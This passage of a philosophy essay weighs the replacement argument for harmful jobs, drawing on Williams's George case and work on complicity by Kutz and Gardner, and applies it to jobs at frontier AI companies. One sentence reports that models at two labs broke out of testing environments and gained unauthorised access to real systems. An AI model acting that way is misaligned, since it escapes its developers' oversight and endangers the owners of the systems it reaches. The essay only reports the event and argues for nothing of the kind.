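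80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill helped to write, is more cautious still. It advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even for people who care only about consequences and expect someone to replace them. Such jobs can damage a person's character and reputation, and people tend to overestimate the good they will do. Weapons development is on its list of jobs to avoid, though 80,000 Hours says it has not researched the list thoroughly. The article still treats Schindler as an exception. As a rough guide, it suggests that benefits about a hundred times larger than the harms may justify a job that would otherwise be wrong, and that two to five times may be enough if the harm is a side effect. In the invented example, George does 6 units of harm to prevent 10, which is below both thresholds before counting his family's gain.

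However, the advice assumes that people can usually get a better job. George has been struggling to find any job, so the advice applies less well to him than to the graduates who normally read it.

### Where the argument stops

MacAskill does not defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard or child trafficker. He says the moral reasons against them are much stronger, that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, and that a philanthropist who did it would bring philanthropy into disrepute.

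*If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog, objects that the replacement argument itself sets no moral limit. Some people who think well of themselves commit terrible crimes, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools. Reputation does not mark the limit either, because many people despised bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, while some communities admire drug dealers.

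In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a limit. Reprehensible careers, he suggested, involve inherently immoral acts such as gross violations of rights, while controversial careers do harm only indirectly. The post's author replied with a case in which ten hit men each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill, but the ten doses together are fatal. The case shows that sharing out a murder does not excuse the murderers, much as sharing out the theft did not excuse Glover's bandits. It is less of a problem for Chappell, who can say that the ten men together violate the victim's rights. His proposal deals well with the hit man, but George is harder to classify because he would not kill anyone himself, yet his work is much more closely connected with killing than a stockbroker's is.

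In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, John Forge argues that weapons research is wrong in almost all circumstances. He holds that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm people unless the harm is justified, and because designs do not wear out, researchers cannot know who will use theirs in fifty years' time. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to protect his country, and sixty years later was distressed to see people using it to kill civilians. Forge also denies that any weapon is purely defensive, since an aggressor can use a missile shield to block retaliation. His one exception, which he admits may be utopian, is research under an immediate threat of aggression, by scientists who keep the rights to their work and have the weapons destroyed afterwards.

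A consequentialist can reply that the rival's designs would last just as long as George's, and that there would be more of them. But if George's slowness only delays a weapon by two years, the world still has it indefinitely after that. The delay might matter a great deal if a war broke out in those two years, and very little otherwise. R − G is therefore smaller than the difference in zeal suggests, unless the rival would make some discoveries that the laboratory would never make without him.

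Forge's account of the atomic bomb also shows how a prediction about a rival can be wrong. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on the bomb because he feared that German scientists would build one first. Forge writes that by the time the Americans had a working design, it was clear that Germany had never had a bomb programme. Szilard and others urged the American government to demonstrate the weapon on an uninhabited island, but it bombed two Japanese cities instead.

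### Complicity without making a difference

Even if the older chemist is right about everything and George's acceptance reduces the harm, George would still be helping to make chemical weapons, and many people would hold him partly responsible for them. Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by taking part in it, even if doing so does not change the outcome.

In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), Christopher Kutz develops this idea through the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no ordinary crew member made a real difference to the firestorm, but Kutz holds each of them accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Peter Levine explains that this accountability calls for responses such as regret and self-scrutiny. We would think badly of an airman who said he did not care what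 happened because he had not affected the number of deaths.

George's case closely resembles one of Kutz's examples, which Herlinde Pauer-Studer discusses in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory that takes money from the US Defense Department for technology with likely military uses. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she is accountable for that project "independently of the actual difference" she makes. Pauer-Studer thinks he relies too much on psychology, since some people can separate their work from its purpose without discomfort. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works for. Miriam's defense would fail for George on this account too, because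 a chemist in a weapons laboratory cannot coherently describe his job as having nothing to do with weapons.

Glover rejects the idea that taking part matters in this way. He calls it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man may have to let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer because the man keeps himself out of wrongdoing. He also thinks the principle depends on a doubtful belief that causing harm is worse than deliberately letting the same harm happen.

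Glover also replies to Williams's point about integrity. A person can feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about their value to medicine and decide that the revulsion was excessive, without losing integrity. Glover suspects that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. If Jim said that he could not bring himself to shoot, we might admire his character and still think he had made the wrong choice. We would admire him less if he said that he had read Williams and was letting nineteen more people die to preserve his integrity.

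Glover's distinction is compatible with part of Kutz's view. A person can be accountable for a wrong without having made the wrong choice. George could take the job because it leads to less harm and still owe an explanation to anyone his weapons injured, and he could not deny his part in the research.

John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, disagrees with Kutz and argues that complicity in a wrong requires a causal contribution to it, though the contribution need not be necessary. Someone who lends a burglar tools has helped with the burglary even if the burglar could have got in without them. George would contribute in this sense by doing the research, so the disagreement hardly affects his case.

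Gardner's treatment of the arms dealer's excuse matters more for George. A dealer who says that somebody else would have sold the weapons is still responsible for his own sales. He might be able to justify them if they prevented worse sales, but only if he made them for that reason. A consequentialist would say that the dealer's reasons make no difference to the outcome. For Gardner, though, the rival's zeal can help to justify George's taking the job only if George takes it partly to keep the rival out. The older chemist can honestly say that he made the offer partly for that reason, but George could not say the same about accepting it if he took the job only for the salary.

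## Applying the arguments to jobs at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees believe that this technology could escape human control and kill everyone. Someone who shares that fear and is offered a job at one of these companies is in a position much like George's, and may well hear that a less worried person will take the job if they turn it down.

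Two of the most detailed discussions of such jobs mention neither George nor Williams, although their arguments have the same structure as George's case. They are 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) and philosopher Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 explanation of why he was joining Anthropic. The closest link to Williams is through MacAskill, who helped write the general advice on harmful jobs that the 80,000 Hours article recommends.

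### George and three applicants

Imagine three people with offers from a frontier AI company. An engineer fears advanced AI but would work on making models more capable. A safety researcher has the same fear and would study how to keep models under control. A believer thinks the company does good overall and would gladly help it in any role.

| | George | Engineer | Safety researcher | Believer |
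|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm expected | Chemical and biological weapons | Dangerous AI arrives sooner | Some speeding up, set against lower risk | Little, by the believer's own estimate |
| Replacement | Almost certain, and keener | Likely, perhaps less skilled and less worried | Less certain, because few people have the skills | Likely, and about as keen |
| Commitments | Against the work | Against the work | Against reckless development, but for the task itself | For the company |
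| Alternatives | Hardly any | Many | Government institutes, nonprofits, universities | Many |

The engineer is closest to George in conviction but has much less reason to accept the job. People whom frontier AI companies want to hire can usually find other well-paid work, so the engineer's family would not suffer much if the engineer refused.

Accepting the job is easier to defend for the safety researcher than for George, because the researcher reduces harm by doing the job well. George reduces it only by working less hard than his rival would, and he has to hide this from his employer. The researcher can also easily meet Gardner's condition of acting in order to prevent something worse.

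The believer, who feels no conflict but may be wrong about the company, is more like George's rival than like George.

Williams asked how much it matters that possible victims are hypothetical or far away. Human extinction from AI is still a forecast, but some of the danger is already real. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

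### The 80,000 Hours review

80,000 Hours published its review in June 2023 and last updated it substantially in August 2024. After three surveys of people it regards as experts, its recommendation is "it's complicated".

The case for joining rests mainly on jobs that aim to reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety research, writing the company's safety policies and stopping thieves from copying its models. People in these jobs have better models, more computing power and stronger collaborators than they would have elsewhere. A responsible company might also lead its rivals to act more responsibly. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models safely probably influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

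The case against joining is that most jobs at these companies bring powerful AI closer and leave less time to make it safe. This applies even to marketing, recruitment and sales, because they help the company succeed. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal. It allows some exceptions to its rule against speeding up AI. For example, if research slowed while computing power kept growing, the next advances might come more suddenly and be harder to manage.

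When 80,000 Hours wrote this, it thought the companies could plausibly succeed in the next few decades. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, a few months gained or lost matter more now than they did in 2024.

The review calls the replacement argument "not that strong". A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and doing the job better is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant adds to the work that gets done. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be worth considering.

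These facts about hiring count against taking the engineer's job, unless the replacement would be much more reckless, but they count in favour of taking the safety researcher's job at the same company, because being better than the next candidate is an advantage in a job that reduces risk.

80,000 Hours also discusses an anonymous adviser's argument that one more person working on AI capabilities makes little difference. About 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more would add only a 6,000th. The adviser thought that what the person learned could later do much more for safety. But as Glover's bandits show, a small share of a large harm can still be large. If AI had a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, a 6,000th of the expected deaths would be about 133,000. This estimate is crude because risk does not rise in proportion to the number of researchers,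 but the benefits to safety would have to be very large to outweigh even a small fraction of those deaths. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument but does not rule it out.

The review's last reply to the replacement argument is that if people believe their work would be harmful overall, there is "a strong common-sense moral case" against doing it themselves, even if someone else certainly would. The review does not explain why. Williams could appeal to the applicant's commitments and Kutz to complicity, but a consequentialist would probably accept neither. The rule also applies only to people who think their own work does harm overall, so it leaves the safety researcher free to accept a job.

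### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems might seek power. He was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave.

He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He says nobody would allow any of them to try in a wiser and better coordinated world. His opinion of these companies' work is about as low as George's opinion of the work he is offered.

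Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study the most advanced models, share what it learns and support regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits this comparison depends on what its staff would do instead.

He does not think his decision depends on this judgement. Someone who joins a harmful institution will usually make it more effective, so the default assumption should be that joining does harm. But one person's work can reduce the harm, as a safety researcher's might. He knows people who he thinks do good at companies he considers worse than Anthropic. His view seems right as far as consequences go, because the difference joining makes depends on what the employee adds, not on what the whole company does.

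Carlsmith recognises that work can do good overall and still be wrong. He offers little argument that working at AI companies is permissible, beyond a fairly strong intuition that at least some people he knows act rightly in doing so. An intuition about friends and future colleagues is weak support for such a large claim, although it may be enough to cast doubt on a rule that nobody should ever work for a harmful company. He also says that everyone at Anthropic should face the fact that the company might help to cause human extinction, which is close to Kutz's view of complicity.

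His position is also easier to defend than George's because he could tell his employer and the public exactly what he thought of the company. He agreed beforehand that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there. He says that if he finds he cannot, he will take it as a strong reason to leave.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Companies, like job applicants, can use the replacement argument. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence now are those that appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended this argument in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

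Karnofsky rejects the common view that the AI race is a coordination problem, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to do so alone. He thinks many developers do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, so if Anthropic withdrew, they would be delighted and would take its investors and many of its staff. He also thinks that by staying in the race, Anthropic can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract staff by being responsible, and tell the world what advanced AI can do.

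One objection to this defence concerns correlated choices. Some decision theorists think that people should ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as they do made the same choice, even though no one's choice causes anyone else's. Suppose a company has 100 posts and 120 equally qualified applicants, 60 of whom fear AI. The company can replace any one of the 60 who refuses, but if all 60 refuse, 40 posts stay empty.

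Karnofsky replies that his own choice has little correlation with the choices of people who want to race. He also thinks that if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, progress would slow slightly, but the people who remained would be more reckless and the result would be worse overall. Carlsmith similarly argues that some companies would go ahead whatever their competitors did, so Anthropic cannot treat its own withdrawal as if it were everyone's.

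The reply depends on how many people share the fear and how hard they are to replace. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They say that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the whole frontier. Their position makes the situation look much more like a coordination problem than Karnofsky allows. He could answer that signing a petition requires little sacrifice and that one determined company could keep the race going. But he also says that really low risk would require rules that bind everyone, so the two views differ less about what governments should do than about what a company should do in the meantime.

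The company-level argument also has a weakness that George's does not, because Anthropic entered the race alongside OpenAI, whereas George would keep his rival out of the post by taking it. George's argument would have the same weakness if his rival found work in another laboratory, since George would then add a second weapons researcher. Carlsmith counts the extra pressure on rivals as a downside of Anthropic's existence, but thinks the benefits outweigh it.

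William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, suggests choosing principles that would help people tell whether racing to build a dangerous technology is really the best option or "a hubristic self-delusion". This is sensible, because people at any company can tell themselves that their rivals are worse. Szilard's fear of a German bomb was sincere but mistaken. Karnofsky has an unusually large stake in the question, since he is married to Anthropic's president. That does not refute his argument, but an applicant would want to hear it from someone with a smaller stake.

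### Objections to safety jobs

Even work on safety may speed up AI. One way to make a model safer is to have people rate its answers and then train it to produce the kind they prefer. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, point out that such techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success, because they make models reliably useful. They also discuss an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that preventing small accidents may remove the warnings that would persuade people to ban dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let accidents happen for this purpose.

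80,000 Hours accepts that safety research can accelerate AI but guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises the organisation's job board for sending readers straight to vacancies at AI companies without explaining the possible harms. Someone asks in reply whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind worked on safety. A yes would be hard to accept, but the objection to the job board doesn't depend on it. An applicant decides only whether to become one more safety researcher, and the answer may depend on what they would study.

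Safety staff may also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Carlsmith worries about this, which is partly why he published his disagreements with Anthropic. A well-known recruit can also have a wider influence. The designer Andy Matuschak, in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, notes that young technologists look up to him and that people who copy his work attract more investment to AI. Williams could dismiss the effect of George's example because George was obscure, but Matuschak and Carlsmith are well known and can't dismiss the effect of theirs for that reason.

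Other critics think people who join these companies gradually lose the judgement that made them worth hiring. Pay at AI companies often includes shares, which may lose value if the company slows down for the sake of safety. 80,000 Hours warns that some people stay longer than they think they should because of the money, and that colleagues can change a person's views for bad reasons. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security. He admits the shares could bias him. George's salary would put him under similar pressure, but he needs it far more.

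An applicant who thinks a company is dangerous could also work against it, for example by campaigning for an international treaty, advising a government or testing models for an independent organisation. Carlsmith replies that the world needs better safety research as well as limits on AI, and that people inside a company can help with both. But he had readers and a reputation before he joined, so he might have done a great deal from outside. Venkatesh argued that a utilitarian should count everything George's commitment would otherwise lead him to do, and the same reasoning would apply to Carlsmith.

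### Resignations and protests in 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Coxon rejected this company-level replacement argument. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing ahead.

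Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. By Williams's test, that sacrifice is some evidence against self-indulgence, though Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. His departure also had the kind of side effect Glover hoped refusals would have. According to Fortune, more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him. Few people would have noticed if Coxon had turned down the job.

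Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of what he said but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have much the same fears, so their different choices also depend on what each expects to achieve inside the company, and perhaps on whether he objects to taking part.

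People inside a company can lose their influence suddenly. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company (Jamaica Observer, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, 2026). In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as they used to. They acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the effect on their colleagues, a safety researcher who joins OpenAI now can expect to do less good there than they could have a year earlier.
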